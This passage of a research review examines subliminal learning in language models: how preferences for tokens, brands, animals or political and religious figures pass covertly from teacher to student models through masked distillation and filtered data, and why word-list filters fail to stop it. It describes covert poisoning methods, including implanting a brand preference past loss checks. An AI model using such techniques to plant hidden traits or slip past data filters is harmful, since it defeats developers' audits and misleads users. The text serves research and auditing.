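| 087 | 39% | 33% | 36% |
| cat | 2% | 33% | 2% |

The student ends up favouring "owl" slightly more than the teacher does, because no term in the loss holds "owl" back.

The real students showed the same pattern. When the removed token was "seven", the tokens whose logits rose most were "eight", "nine" and "six". For "owl", they were other spellings of "owl" and related words such as "eagle". Across the whole vocabulary, the rise in a token's logit had a correlation of 0.44 with the similarity between that token's output row and the removed token's row. A single shift of the hidden state, much like the shift that a steering vector produces, could explain 99.5% of the variance in the logit changes.

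### Do the neighbours cause the leak?

Madl intervened on the neighbours (the tokens with the most similar output rows) in four ways to test whether they cause the leak, because a correlation of 0.44 doesn't establish causation.

One test removed the overlap between the token's output row and its neighbours' rows. This requires a set of perpendicular unit vectors u_1, …, u_k that span the same directions as the neighbours' rows. The new row is the old one minus its component along each of these vectors:

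w_t' = w_t − Σ (w_t · u_j) × u_j, for j = 1 to k

In the toy example, making "owl" perpendicular to "087" gives (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48). With this row for "owl", the trained student gives "owl" a probability of 35%, hardly more than the 33% it started with.

In Pythia-410M, the edit cut the leak from about 0.5 to below 0.001. A student trained on the full distribution still reached 0.93 after the edit, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. As a control, Madl made the row perpendicular to the same number of random directions, and this had no effect on the leak. The result held for eight tokens, and in Pythia-6.9B the leak fell from 0.54 to 0.0000004.

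However, the edit also shortens the row, from a length of 1 to 0.6 in the toy example. A shorter row produces smaller logits, so the token might lose probability for that reason alone. The random directions don't control for this well because they usually overlap little with the row and so hardly shorten it. Madl acknowledges the problem and relies on the other tests to rule out this explanation.

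Another test left the output rows alone and removed the neighbours from the loss along with the token itself. For comparison, Madl removed equal numbers of random tokens that were about as frequent as the neighbours:

| Extra tokens removed | Leak without the neighbours | Leak without random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

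These figures come from a single run, but the contrast is clear. A short list of forbidden words would be incomplete, since removing the five closest neighbours left two thirds of the leak. Stopping most of it required removing 100 tokens, or about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

The opposite test raised only the neighbours, using a training target that took their logits from the teacher and all others from the untuned model. The leak was 0.44, nearly as high as with the complete teacher. Madl then added probability to the neighbours in the untuned model's predictions, without using a teacher. Adding a total of 0.2 raised the removed token to 0.07, and adding 0.4 raised it to 0.13. Spreading the same amount over random tokens left it at 0.0002 or less. Raising the neighbours alone can therefore implant a preference for a token, although this crude version had a much smaller effect than a real teacher.

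In the last test, Madl trained one student and swapped in 27 different output rows for the removed token. This shows what the student would have done with each row, because the loss ignores the removed token and its row therefore doesn't affect how the rest of the student trains. Rows with no similarity to the neighbours produced no leak. For the others, the logit rose more the more similar the row was to the neighbours' average (a correlation of 0.73).

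This last result partly follows from the setup, since a token whose row resembles those of rising tokens will necessarily rise with them. But it shows that the leak depends on the position of a token's row rather than on the token's identity. Very close similarity reduced the leak again, because the token then competed with its neighbours for the same probability.

### Brand names and a list of swear words

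Madl repeated the experiment with ten commercial brands whose names are single tokens. The leak in Pythia averaged 0.40 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.75. On average, students gave the removed name a probability about 2,500 times as high as before. Making the name's output row perpendicular to its neighbours again reduced the leak to almost nothing, while the random edit left it at 0.40.

The students also named the brand in every free response to 28 neutral prompts, while the untuned model never did. A developer would quickly notice this, even though checking the training loss would have revealed nothing wrong. A subtler preference would be more useful to someone promoting a brand, but the experiment does not show whether it would pass to a student in the same proportion.

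A preference for a whole class of related names also transferred, raising the class's total probability from 0.0023 to 0.77. Removing all the class's members and their neighbours from the loss reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, so the evidence that neighbours are necessary is weaker for a class of names than for a single name. The brand results also apply only to single-token names, because only the first token of a longer name leaked.

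Developers often filter text with ready-made lists of offensive words. Madl took a list of 403 entries, which yielded 55 single tokens, removed those tokens from the loss, and tested five of them. All five still leaked, with probabilities 1,000 to 100,000 times as high as before training. Madl had chosen tokens whose neighbours were mostly missing from the list, which made the test unfavourable to the filter. The random edit was also a less clean control than before, because it removed 37% to 92% of the leak.

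### Students from other pretraining runs

Subliminal learning through number lists works much better when teacher and student share a base model. Masked distillation doesn't seem to need this. Madl trained RedPajama-INCITE-3B on the probabilities of a Pythia teacher. The two models differ in size, architecture, training data and initial weights but share a tokenizer, so each token has the same ID number in both. Over twelve tokens, the average leak was 0.58, compared with 0.53 for a student that shared the teacher's base. The edit to the output row also stopped the leak in RedPajama for the four tokens on which Madl tried it.

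Madl also used a version of Pythia-410M that its developers had trained separately on text without duplicates. The leak was at least as large in that model as in one with the teacher's own base. But Madl says in one place that this version has the same random seed as the original and in another that it has a new one, so the result is weak evidence that initial weights don't matter. Tang and colleagues also found that some published Pythia models had the same initial weights when they were supposed to have different ones, and had to train replacements.

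The transfer probably happens because different models arrange related words in similar ways. Madl listed the 40 nearest neighbours of each token in Pythia and in RedPajama. The average Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists, was 0.68, which corresponds to about 32 shared neighbours out of 40. Any model that learns English must learn that "seven" and "eight" occur in similar contexts, whereas a link between "owl" and "087" may depend on chance details of one training run.

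The leak was weaker but still present in RWKV-4, a student with a recurrent architecture. This model was so sensitive to changes in its output rows that even the random edit disturbed it. Madl could therefore confirm only that adding probability to the neighbours raised the token's probability.

Teacher and student need a way to match their tokens, and a shared tokenizer provides one automatically. For a Qwen2.5 student with a different tokenizer, Madl built a translation between the two models' output rows, using tokens that spell the same text in both. This recovered about 41% of the usual transfer. The experiment shows that the two models' output rows have a similar layout, but not that traits pass between tokenizers in ordinary training, which would not include such a translation.

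### Can token properties predict the size of the leak?

If neighbours cause the leak, one might expect tokens with closer neighbours to leak more. An early comparison suggested this. Madl put together six pairs of tokens with similar frequency but different similarity to their neighbours, and in Qwen the token with the closer neighbours leaked more in all six. The pattern disappeared when Madl drew 50 tokens per model by frequency and word form, without looking at their neighbours. The table gives the rank correlations between several measures and the leak:

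| Measure | Tokens per model | Pythia | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to neighbours, hand-picked tokens, adjusted for frequency | 12 | −0.40 | +0.34 |
| Similarity to neighbours, sampled tokens | 50 | +0.16 | −0.17 |
| How closely the tokens that the teacher raises cluster together | 12 | −0.28 | −0.05 |
| Token frequency | 12 | +0.43 | +0.38 |

Token frequency predicted the leak better than the other measures did. More frequent tokens leaked more, which fits the earlier evidence that poorly trained tokens make bad targets. But with only twelve tokens, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.43, positive or negative, about one time in six, so frequency is a plausible predictor that needs a larger test.

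Neighbours can cause the leak without predicting its size. Most of these tokens may have neighbours close enough for a leak, so that its size depends on other things, such as how strongly the teacher raises those neighbours and how many other tokens compete for the same probability.

The leak exceeded 0.30 for only 14% of the sampled tokens in Pythia and 40% in Qwen, so an average single-token word may leak far less than the number words and animal names in the main experiments.

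A model's dimensions didn't predict the leak any better. If the links came from a shortage of space in the hidden state, they should weaken as the hidden state gets wider relative to the vocabulary. In Pythia, the leak instead rose from 0.02 at 70 million parameters to 0.65 at 1.4 billion, and was still 0.57 at 6.9 billion. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma-3-1B have almost the same ratio of width to vocabulary, but their leaks were 0.79 and 0.02. Part of that gap arose because the Gemma teacher had acquired a weaker preference. Still, the results suggest that the important links come from what a model learned about related words rather than from a shortage of space.

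### How hidden is this channel?

Masked distillation is less covert than the owl experiment because its carriers are often easy to recognise. Someone who saw a teacher raise "eight", "nine" and "six" would suspect a link to numbers. Some of the sampled tokens that leaked had less revealing neighbours, so recognisable carriers are common but not essential. When "owl" was masked, the loss still included other spellings of the word, so the concept's name was not completely removed. To test whether a concept leaks without being named, an assessor should remove every spelling in the inventory.

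The leak also occurred when the student trained without the teacher's probabilities. In one version, the student trained only on the teacher's most likely token at each position, excluding the removed one, and the leak was 0.51, compared with 0.55 for full probabilities. But the carriers are then words in the training data that anyone can read. The leak was smaller on more natural text. It was 0.23 on passages that the base model had written. On human-written text without the trait token, it was 0.15 after subtracting the change in a control, compared with 0.49 on random tokens.

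Madl also tested number sequences, the format of the owl experiment. The teacher favoured one digit, and the student trained on number lists with that digit left out of the loss. The digit's average probability on neutral prompts rose about 110-fold, from 0.00015 to 0.017, but this was only a thirtieth of the main result. Even when the loss included the digit, its probability reached only 0.07 to 0.23. Editing the output row removed the leak, so neighbours play a part with this kind of data, but Madl doesn't claim that they are the main carrier.

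This test also differs from the owl experiment because its lists were full of items closely related to the preferred concept. Of the favourite digit's 40 nearest neighbours, 36 were other numbers, whereas lists of numbers contain nothing related to "owl". The result is therefore weak evidence about how a love of animals passes through numbers.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the spread of a preference to related concepts is separate from the links between concepts and numbers. Zhao and Zhong trained students on data from teachers with different favourite colours, animals and cities, and measured how much each of 30 candidate answers gained. A teacher that loved emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". The teacher's favourite gained the most in only 25% of cases, though chance would give one in 30. Preferences spread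 to related concepts even when the training data contained no related words. But when the data consisted of two-digit numbers, measures based on the numbers linked to each answer correlated only weakly with the pattern of transfer (−0.13 to 0.28).

Madl's teachers are also unusual because they simply produce one token more often on neutral prompts, a much cruder trait than preferring owls when asked about animals. In Kim and Choi's experiments, fine-tuned teachers stored a preference as a push toward the first token of the animal's name, while teachers given a system prompt stored it as a concept with many associations. Removing a token could therefore work differently on a prompted teacher. A tendency such as sycophancy, which has no single token to remove, hardly depended on neighbours in Madl's tests.

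### Removing every animal name

An October 2026 study by Tang and colleagues comes closer to testing an ordinary preference. For their soft-label experiments, in which the teacher scores the student's own text, they fine-tuned a Pythia-160M teacher on synthetic documents that mention in passing how much people love bears. In the version relevant here, the loss included only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, which transferred the preference better than using the full vocabulary did.

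To test whether the animals' names carried the preference, Tang and colleagues removed the 43 single-token spellings of ten animals, including five for "bear", from both models' logits before the softmax. Transfer fell sharply but stayed higher than in control students, whose teacher had read documents without animals. The names had contributed a lot to the transfer even though they were rarely among the teacher's ten most likely tokens. The same happened with lion, eagle, and preferences for trees and colours. One exception was pine, which kept most of its transfer, though that had been small before the removal.

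These results agree fairly well with Madl's. In Madl's experiments, removing one token left about half of the effect, and removing its neighbours as well left little. The 43 tokens included the target and 38 spellings of other animals, many of them probably neighbours of "bear", so one would expect a large drop. The sizes of the two drops aren't comparable, though, because the studies used different teachers, texts and losses.

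It is unclear what carried the rest of the preference. Pythia's tokenizer splits "bears" without a leading space into two tokens, so it stayed in the loss, as did "Bear" and "Bears". Related words outside the ten animals also stayed, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may have carried the preference.

Results on transfer between models also appear to conflict. Madl's leak was as strong in a separately trained student as in one with the teacher's base. But when Tang and colleagues used a Pythia-160M teacher and a Pythia-410M student, removing the animal names eliminated almost all of the transfer. One possible explanation is that related words carry a preference between any two models with the same tokenizer, while a second, weaker signal works only if both start from the same weights. Removing the animal names would take away most of the first signal and leave the second,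 which wouldn't work on a student with a different base. To test this, one could keep removing related words in the same-base case until transfer stops falling, then check whether the remaining transfer disappears when the student has a different base.

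## Comparing one-token and multi-token concepts

The brands and words that leaked in masked distillation were single tokens, but many concepts have names that span several tokens, such as "New York City". Splitting a name into several tokens seems to protect the concept from covert manipulation when training mainly raises the probability of one token, but it seems to give little protection when the training data carries the concept's meaning. The evidence for both claims is indirect, because experiments on long and short names have also differed in other ways.

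### Only the first piece leaks

Madl also tried masked distillation with a multi-token name, removing all of its tokens from the loss. Only the first token became more likely in the student, not the full name, whereas single-token brand names had become much more likely.

A name that spans several tokens has no single output row that can resemble those of the tokens the teacher favours. Suppose a tokenizer splits "quoll", an Australian marsupial, into "qu" and "oll". A teacher that raises the probability of tokens similar to "qu" will also raise the student's probability of "qu", but this doesn't teach the student to continue with "oll".

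By the chain rule of probability, the full name's probability is

p(quoll) = p(qu) × p(oll, given qu)

Suppose "quoll" is split into the tokens "qu" and "oll". If "qu" has a probability of 0.1% and "oll" follows it 5% of the time, "quoll" has a probability of 0.005%. If training raises "qu" to 10% and "oll" still follows it 5% of the time, "quoll" also becomes 100 times as likely. "Quoll" stays at 0.005% only if "oll" follows "qu" just 0.05% of the time. This can happen because a student that gives "qu" and similar tokens more probability everywhere will also do so right after "qu", which leaves less probability for "oll".

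Madl's result is therefore plausible but hard to interpret. Madl reports in one sentence, without figures, that the "full continuation" did not improve. If "full continuation" means only the pieces after the first, the full name may have gained as much as its first piece did. Madl draws no conclusion about long names. The paper's appendix does describe a "multi-token" trait that transferred, but that trait was a preference for a class of animal words.

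### How a teacher holds a preference

Kim and Choi found that the first token of a name matters much more for some teachers than for others. They made the teachers by giving Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B preferences in two ways. Prompted teachers had a system prompt such as "You love ravens". Fine-tuned teachers had no such prompt but were trained on 200 answers like "My favorite animal is the raven", mixed with 400 ordinary answers. The traits were eight emotions and eight rare animals. At least five of the animal names have a word fragment as their first token, such as "ch" for chub and "war" for warbler.

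Prompted teachers represented the preference as a concept, with a meaning and a category as well as a word form. For example, Qwen teachers prompted to love big or fast animals wrote larger numbers. Kim and Choi subtracted the share of three-digit numbers below 300 from the share at 700 or above, then compared the difference with a neutral teacher's. Across 28 animals, the result had a correlation of 0.50 with the logarithm of body weight and 0.49 with the logarithm of top speed.

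An intervention supports this explanation. Kim and Choi used prompts that named no animal to find directions in the model's activations for size and speed. They then held the activations' components along these directions at neutral values while the teachers wrote. This reduced the standard deviation between animals from 2.8 percentage points to 1.3, while doing the same with two random directions changed nothing. The spelling of "lion" contains no information about size, so the effect must come from what the model has learned about lions.

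In fine-tuned teachers, the preference was mostly for the first token of the name. In number lists, that token was among the four that gained most, out of about 150,000 in Qwen's vocabulary. In the prompted chub teacher, the related word that gained most was "fish", but in the fine-tuned one "fish" ranked only 2,588th. Fine-tuning had attached the warbler teacher's preference to "war", the first token of "warbler", so when Kim and Choi stopped this teacher from writing numbers, it wrote words about war, such as "battle" and "soldier", more often than control teachers did.

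The training data explains this. The sentence "My favorite animal is the warbler" differs between animals only in the name, so only the name's tokens can train the model to prefer a particular animal. The gradient at the name's first token pointed largely along that token's output row, with a cosine of 0.77 to 0.85. The model then learned to favour that token in almost every context. Averaged over four animals, the token's probability rose about 130-fold in number lists and 15-fold even after "The capital of France is".

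Teachers trained on answers about disliking an animal promoted its name just as much as teachers trained on liking it, so the term "preference" overstates what this recipe produces. An assessor can check for this by asking a model for its least favourite animal as well as its favourite. The result depends on the recipe, since the teachers did distinguish liking from disliking when Kim and Choi trained liking and disliking on separate questions.

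If a fine-tuned teacher promotes only one token, a one-token name gets the full effect, while a name split into several tokens shares it with every other word that starts with the same token. Token count should then matter more for fine-tuned teachers than for prompted ones, such as the teacher in the original owl experiment. Kim and Choi did not test this prediction. Their main student experiments used one pair of prompted teachers, for raven and snail.

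### Names that were already likely

Token count could also matter indirectly, by making a name less likely in the first place. Kim and Choi blocked all the symbols that a teacher needed for its task, such as every digit in a number list, and measured how often it wrote the name of its trait instead. Names that the neutral model already found likely leaked more. The table gives the median rank correlation between a name's baseline log-probability and its leak rate:

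| Teacher | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Lesci and colleagues found that a string is more probable when it has its own token, which suggests how token count could contribute to these correlations. A name split into several tokens would start from a lower probability, so the same push would leave it less likely to appear. The weaker correlations for fine-tuned teachers would make sense if the push acts on the first token, whose probability may be quite different from the full name's.

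However, there is no sign in Kim and Choi's counts that names split into several tokens leaked less. Across both models, both kinds of teacher and all six output formats, the rare animals' names leaked in 140 of 192 cases. The emotion words leaked in 100 of 192, although words like "angry" and "calm" are common and probably single tokens. Animals and emotions differ in too many ways for this to show that split names leak more. These figures also describe what a teacher writes when its normal output is blocked, and a student may learn something different from ordinary number lists.

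### Scoring a name made of several tokens

To compare long and short names, an assessor needs a score that treats them fairly. The chain rule gives the exact log-probability of a name with the tokens y₁ to y_k after a prompt x:

log p(name) = Σ log p(y_i, given x and the tokens before y_i), for i = 1 to k

Researchers also use two shortcuts. One is to score only the first token, and the other is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. Suppose that "cat" is one token with a probability of 0.1%, and that "snail" consists of "sn", also at 0.1%, and "ail", which follows "sn" half the time. Converted back into probabilities, the three scores are:

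| Score | cat | snail |
|---|---|---|
| First token alone | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sum of log-probabilities | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Mean log-probability per token | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The sum correctly makes "snail" half as likely as "cat", since the model writes it half as often. The mean makes "snail" look 22 times as likely as "cat", because "ail" is easy to predict after "sn". The first token's probability also includes every other word that starts with "sn". Velmurugan used only the first token for animal names, to match earlier work, so the score for "sea turtle" was presumably the score for "sea".

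To measure how much more likely a name has become, the assessor subtracts the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities before training from the sum after training. The assessor doesn't need to correct for length, because the name has the same number of tokens both times. Dividing by the number of tokens would introduce a bias. If two names both become ten times as likely, both sums rise by 2.3, but the mean rises by 2.3 for a one-token name and by only 0.77 for a three-token name, which wrongly makes the longer name look harder to manipulate.

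### How averaging creates a false link

Velmurugan's experiments with Qwen3 show how much the choice of score can matter. Because Qwen3 splits numbers into digits, longer numbers have more tokens. The table shows how well a number's score after a prompt to love an animal correlated with the animal's score after a prompt to love the number, averaged over 18 animals:

| Score for the number | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
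|---|---|---|
| Sum, all lengths together | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| Mean per token, all lengths together | +0.097 | +0.233 |
| Standardised within each length | −0.049 | −0.032 |
| Sum, three-digit numbers only | −0.050 | −0.048 |
| First digit, three-digit numbers only | +0.024 | +0.021 |

Averaging turned a negative correlation into a positive one, which someone could mistake for evidence of token entanglement. The positive correlation came entirely from differences between short and long numbers. An invented example with four numbers shows how this happens:

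| Number | Tokens | Sum for the number after "love owls" | Mean per token | Log-probability of "owl" after "love the number" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | −4 | −4 | −5.1 |
| 3 | 1 | −5 | −5 | −4.9 |
| 412 | 3 | −6 | −2 | −4.1 |
| 580 | 3 | −9 | −3 | −3.9 |

Between the two one-digit numbers, the one that owls make more likely promotes owls less. The same is true of the two three-digit numbers, so the correlation within each length is −1. Across all four numbers, the correlation is −0.89 for the sums and +0.79 for the means. The signs differ because the three-digit numbers happen to promote owls more, and they have the lowest sums, because they have more terms, but the highest means, because they have more tokens to divide by.

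The covariance, from which the correlation is calculated, has two parts:

total covariance = average covariance within lengths + covariance between the averages for each length

Only the first part concerns a link between particular numbers and owls. One can isolate it by comparing only names with the same token count, or by standardising both measurements within each count, which means subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The sum and the mean then give identical results, because within a group they differ only by a constant factor.

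Velmurugan tested two small models without training them, and the split items were numbers. But the same error could arise with animals or brands if an assessor combined one-token and three-token names in a single correlation.

### One digit per token or three

Digit tokenization also affects which tokens in a number list carry the preference. Kim and Choi suggest that Llama's three-digit number tokens spread the pressure from a trait over many tokens.

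Suppose a preference increases the share of a teacher's three-digit numbers that start with 8 from 10% to 12%. In Qwen, this raises the probability of one token, "8", by two percentage points at the first position. In Llama, the same change is spread over the 100 tokens from "800" to "899", and the probability of each rises from about 0.10% to 0.12%.

The reverse is true of a preference for one particular number. Llama can double the probability of "087" by raising the probability of a single token. Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, so raising "0" at the first position also promotes every other number that starts with 0. To promote only 087, it has to raise "7" specifically after "08". An assessor should therefore count whole numbers in lists from Llama, and digits by position and context in lists from Qwen.

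In Kim and Choi's data, a Qwen teacher that loved slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly more often than a neutral teacher did. Digits with this kind of excess appeared in number lists for seven of the eight emotions in Qwen but for none in Llama. Tokenization may not be the only reason, because an excess had to reach 1.47 percentage points to count in Llama but only 0.50 in Qwen. Llama's threshold was higher because its number lists varied more between neutral prompts. The direction of the effect also differed, with trait prompts raising the numbers for 54 of 60 traits in Qwen and lowering them for 41 of 60 in Llama.

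The type of carrier seems to matter less for which related concepts a preference spreads to. Zhao and Zhong trained Qwen2.5 students on a teacher's probabilities for either numbers or random tokens, then compared how strongly groups of related traits affected one another under each. The patterns were similar, with correlations of 0.76, 0.96 and 0.77 for the three categories of traits. None of these studies trained the same model with both ways of splitting digits, which would directly test whether the splitting matters.

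### Long names that transfer through ordinary text

*Subliminal Learning Across Models* (draganover, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a long name doesn't protect a concept from covert manipulation. It used an early version of phantom transfer, in which student models train on a biased teacher's filtered answers to ordinary requests. The teacher was Gemma 3 12B, and the targets were New York City, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and Catholicism. The students, which included Qwen and OLMo models, began to name the target when asked for their favourite place, leader or religion. "New York City" is three words, so a standard tokenizer needs at least three tokens for it.

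*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, repeated this on a larger scale, without New York City as a target. The filter combined about 100 search patterns for each target with a language model that had been told how the attack worked and rated every answer three times. It removed any answer with a trace of the preference, which left answers such as "59°" to a request to convert a temperature. The table shows how often three of the student models named the target after training on 20,000 of Gemma's answers. Students trained on neutral answers never named it.

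| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

"Ronald Reagan" takes at least two tokens in all three models, yet it had both the highest and the lowest rate in the table. Token count therefore explains little of the variation here, and the choice of student matters a lot.

Other results suggest that the signal is in the meaning of the answers. Transfer still occurred when another model paraphrased every answer, which changes many of the tokens. Transfer was also stronger with open-ended requests, which let the teacher choose what to write about. With 5,000 answers to open-ended requests, a student gave Catholicism as its answer more than 50% of the time, compared with less than 20% for requests that were only moderately open.

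The students' mistakes were also related to the targets in meaning but not in spelling. In the 2025 experiments, some students that should have loved Stalin preferred Lenin, and some that should have loved Catholicism chose Eastern Orthodoxy. This is what one would expect if the students had learned something about a concept and then produced a name that fitted it.

Some of the associations are visible in the text. For example, the answer "Traffic gridlock after a sudden snowstorm" passed the filters in the New York dataset. The targets have short forms, such as "Reagan", "UK" and "NYC", some of which may be single tokens. A student could have learned to favour the short form first, so these results don't prove that the long spelling itself is easy to promote.

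### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares matched concepts that differ only in token count. A fair comparison would use one model, pairs of names that are about equally common, and teachers that hold each preference equally strongly. The main analysis should not also match the names on baseline probability. Splitting a name into several tokens may lower that probability, so matching on it would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

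A cleaner comparison would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the tokenizer has a single token for the target word. The experimenter would then give teachers the preference by prompting or fine-tuning, train students on their outputs, and score the full name. If Kim and Choi's account is right, removing the word's token should reduce transfer much more from fine-tuned teachers than from prompted ones.

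It would be easier to use an existing model and split the word by hand, for example by writing "owl" as "o" and "wl" in a teacher's fine-tuning data. This keeps the word's meaning and frequency constant. But the model would rarely have seen "owl" split that way, so weak transfer could come from the unfamiliar split rather than the number of tokens.

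## Token measures compared with other predictors

The token measures tested so far predict transfer poorly. The similarity between output rows only weakly predicts which number promotes which animal, and the closeness of a token's neighbours only weakly predicts how far it leaks in masked distillation. Measures of how the model represents a concept internally have worked better. The most promising is steerability, or how well a steering vector can push the model towards the concept. However, steerability has not been compared with token count or frequency on the same set of concepts, so it isn't clear how much the token measures would add.

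### Steerability

In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues proposed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student in the owl experiment learns a steering vector. A system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, even while the teacher is writing numbers. The shift leaves faint traces in the numbers. The student can fit those traces by learning a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals.

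To test this, they made one steering vector from the teacher's activations with and without the cat prompt, and another from the student's activations before and after training. The two vectors became closely aligned over the first 1,000 training steps, whereas students trained on neutral numbers reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding the vector to a model without the cat prompt, then training a student on that model's numbers, gave the student a preference for cats. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed over half of the preference, so a single direction explains much of the effect but not all.

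If this account is right, an animal should transfer only if its vector can make the model prefer it. Blank and colleagues checked this on 16 animals. They measured how often Qwen2.5-7B named each animal at the most effective steering setting, and how often a student did so after training on numbers. The two rates had a rank correlation of 0.752. Steering never produced raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these transferred. Steering worked well for peacocks, but they had not transferred after two passes through the data. After ten passes, they transferred at about the rate that steering predicted. Steerability also predicted transfer in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B.

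Word frequency doesn't easily explain the four failures, since "rabbit" and "frog" are everyday words. "Rabbit" was also one of the six animals in the Pythia experiments of Tang and colleagues, where almost all students with the same base model as their teacher acquired the teacher's preference. But those experiments used a different tokenizer and fine-tuned teachers instead of prompted ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference.

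With only 16 animals, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, by a standard approximation. The number data that the team released also had a flaw. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, found that the roughly 30,000 requests had all used the same random seed. This reduced the entropy of the first number in each reply from 9.6 bits to 6.7, which is like choosing from about 100 numbers instead of nearly 800. If the data for all 16 animals had this flaw, some animals may have failed because the data was too uniform.

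The team then replaced the prompts with steering vectors for writing styles and moods. The vectors for pirate speech, Shakespearean English, happiness, nature and concise writing had strong effects on the teacher, while those for baby talk and Gen-Z slang showed in fewer than 20% of its answers. For every vector, including random ones, the students' activations shifted in the matching direction, but their behaviour changed clearly only when the vector had a strong effect on the teacher. A concept that fails to transfer may therefore still leave a trace in the student's activations that an auditor could find.

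### The strength of the teacher's preference

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. Steerability also correlated strongly with transfer in their Pythia experiments, but they could no longer detect the correlation after controlling for teacher preference, the probability that the teacher names the animal when asked for its favourite. Teacher preference is also easier to measure, since it requires no access to activations.

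One common way to control for a third variable is partial correlation. With S for steerability, T for transfer and P for teacher preference, it is

r(S, T given P) = (r_ST − r_SP × r_TP) / √((1 − r_SP²) × (1 − r_TP²))

Suppose steerability has a correlation of 0.72 with transfer and 0.9 with teacher preference, and teacher preference has a correlation of 0.8 with transfer. The numerator of the partial correlation between steerability and transfer, controlling for teacher preference, is then 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. Steerability predicts transfer well on its own but adds nothing once the teacher's preference is known.

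This doesn't refute the result for the 16 animals, because the two teams compared different things. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their teachers with many combinations of learning rate, training length and adapter size, so teachers of the same animal could differ in how strongly they preferred it. Blank and colleagues used similar prompts for different animals. A teacher told that it loves frogs will almost certainly name frogs when asked, so all 16 teachers probably had a strong preference. In that case, teacher preference can't explain why only some animals transferred. One could settle this by measuring how often each of the 16 prompted teachers names its animal and repeating the analysis with that number included.

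A teacher's preference does not fully predict transfer, even in Tang's own experiments. In the soft-label experiments, moving the mentions of people's love of bears from the end of each synthetic document to the start greatly reduced transfer but left the teacher about as biased. Writing the mentions in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened transfer. An auditor who only asks a teacher about its favourite animal would miss these differences in transfer.

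The student matters too. Tang and colleagues took 13 checkpoints from the pretraining of a Pythia model and trained every checkpoint, as a student, on numbers from teachers made from every checkpoint. A simple product described the results well:

transfer(teacher i, student j) ≈ a_i × b_j

Here a_i is how well checkpoint i passes on a preference, and b_j is how well checkpoint j picks one up. With a correction for how close the two checkpoints are, these terms explained 95–98% of the variation in the Pythia models. The two abilities develop separately. In Pythia-160M, for example, the checkpoint at 85,000 steps was a better teacher than student. If a concept fails to pass between two copies of one model, the model may be a poor teacher, a poor student or both, and the concept might still transfer from a different teacher.

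### When a related concept gains more

Zhao and Zhong arranged the gains of all candidate answers, not only the teacher's favourite, in a trait-transfer matrix. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, it contains

SL(z, z′) = average over questions q of log( p_after(z′ | q) / p_before(z′ | q) )

where p_before is the untuned model's probability for the answer and p_after is the probability after training on the teacher's data. They used ten questions and 30 traits per category, such as 30 colours. The emerald teacher that raised "green" more than "emerald" is one entry in such a matrix.

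In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental setting (75.3%), another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 508 of these, at least one such answer came from the same group as the favourite, for example another shade of red or another city in the same region. Many of the margins were small, and another answer gained at least 1 nat more than the favourite (a factor of about 2.7) in only 46.4% of all combinations.

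The winners might simply be more common words, as "green" is more common than "emerald". The colour vermilion seems to fit this idea. When the teacher loved vermilion, all four reds in one group gained about equally until step 50, and then the paths split:

| Answer | Final gain over a control student | Share of probability among the 30 colours |
|---|---|---|
| red | 10.89 nats (about 54,000-fold) | 17.03% |
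| scarlet | 6.21 nats (about 500-fold) | 82.87% |
| vermilion | 0.16 nats (about 1.2-fold) | 0.0014% |

But the most common word comes out ahead only on the first measure. By the end of training, the student was far more likely to answer "scarlet" than "red", the more common word. Blue is another counterexample. It was by far the untuned model's most likely colour, with 88.5% of the probability among the 30 colours, yet its probability fell early in training for 29 of the 30 teachers.

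A word can also be common in text without being a likely answer. When the teacher loved scarlet, "red" gained slightly more than "scarlet" but ended at 9%, compared with 90% for "scarlet". This suggests that "red" started out as the less likely answer, at least in the lower-case form that Zhao and Zhong scored. They did not test whether word frequency or token count predicts the winner. With 30 names per category, an assessor could test this by counting how often each name appears in an open corpus and comparing the winners with the teachers' favourites.

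An assessment of a safety-relevant concept should also score related concepts. A student model whose teacher favours vermilion would pass a test for vermilion even though its colour preferences had changed completely.

### Predicting the whole matrix

Zhao and Zhong also compared six ways to predict the matrix without training a student. Three of them rely on token entanglement and use subliminal prompting to measure how strongly each of 100 carriers (the items that make up the training data) promotes each answer. In most experiments, the carriers were the numbers 00 to 99.

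- Prompt-vector steering takes the shift that a trait prompt causes in the activations, adds it to the untuned model at a strength of 0.3 and measures how much each answer gains.
- Vector similarity compares the direction of that shift with a vector optimised to produce the answer.
- Carrier-drift similarity checks whether two traits change the probabilities of all 100 carriers in the same way.
- Entangled-carrier information measures how well the ten carriers most strongly linked to an answer distinguish the trait's teacher from a neutral one.
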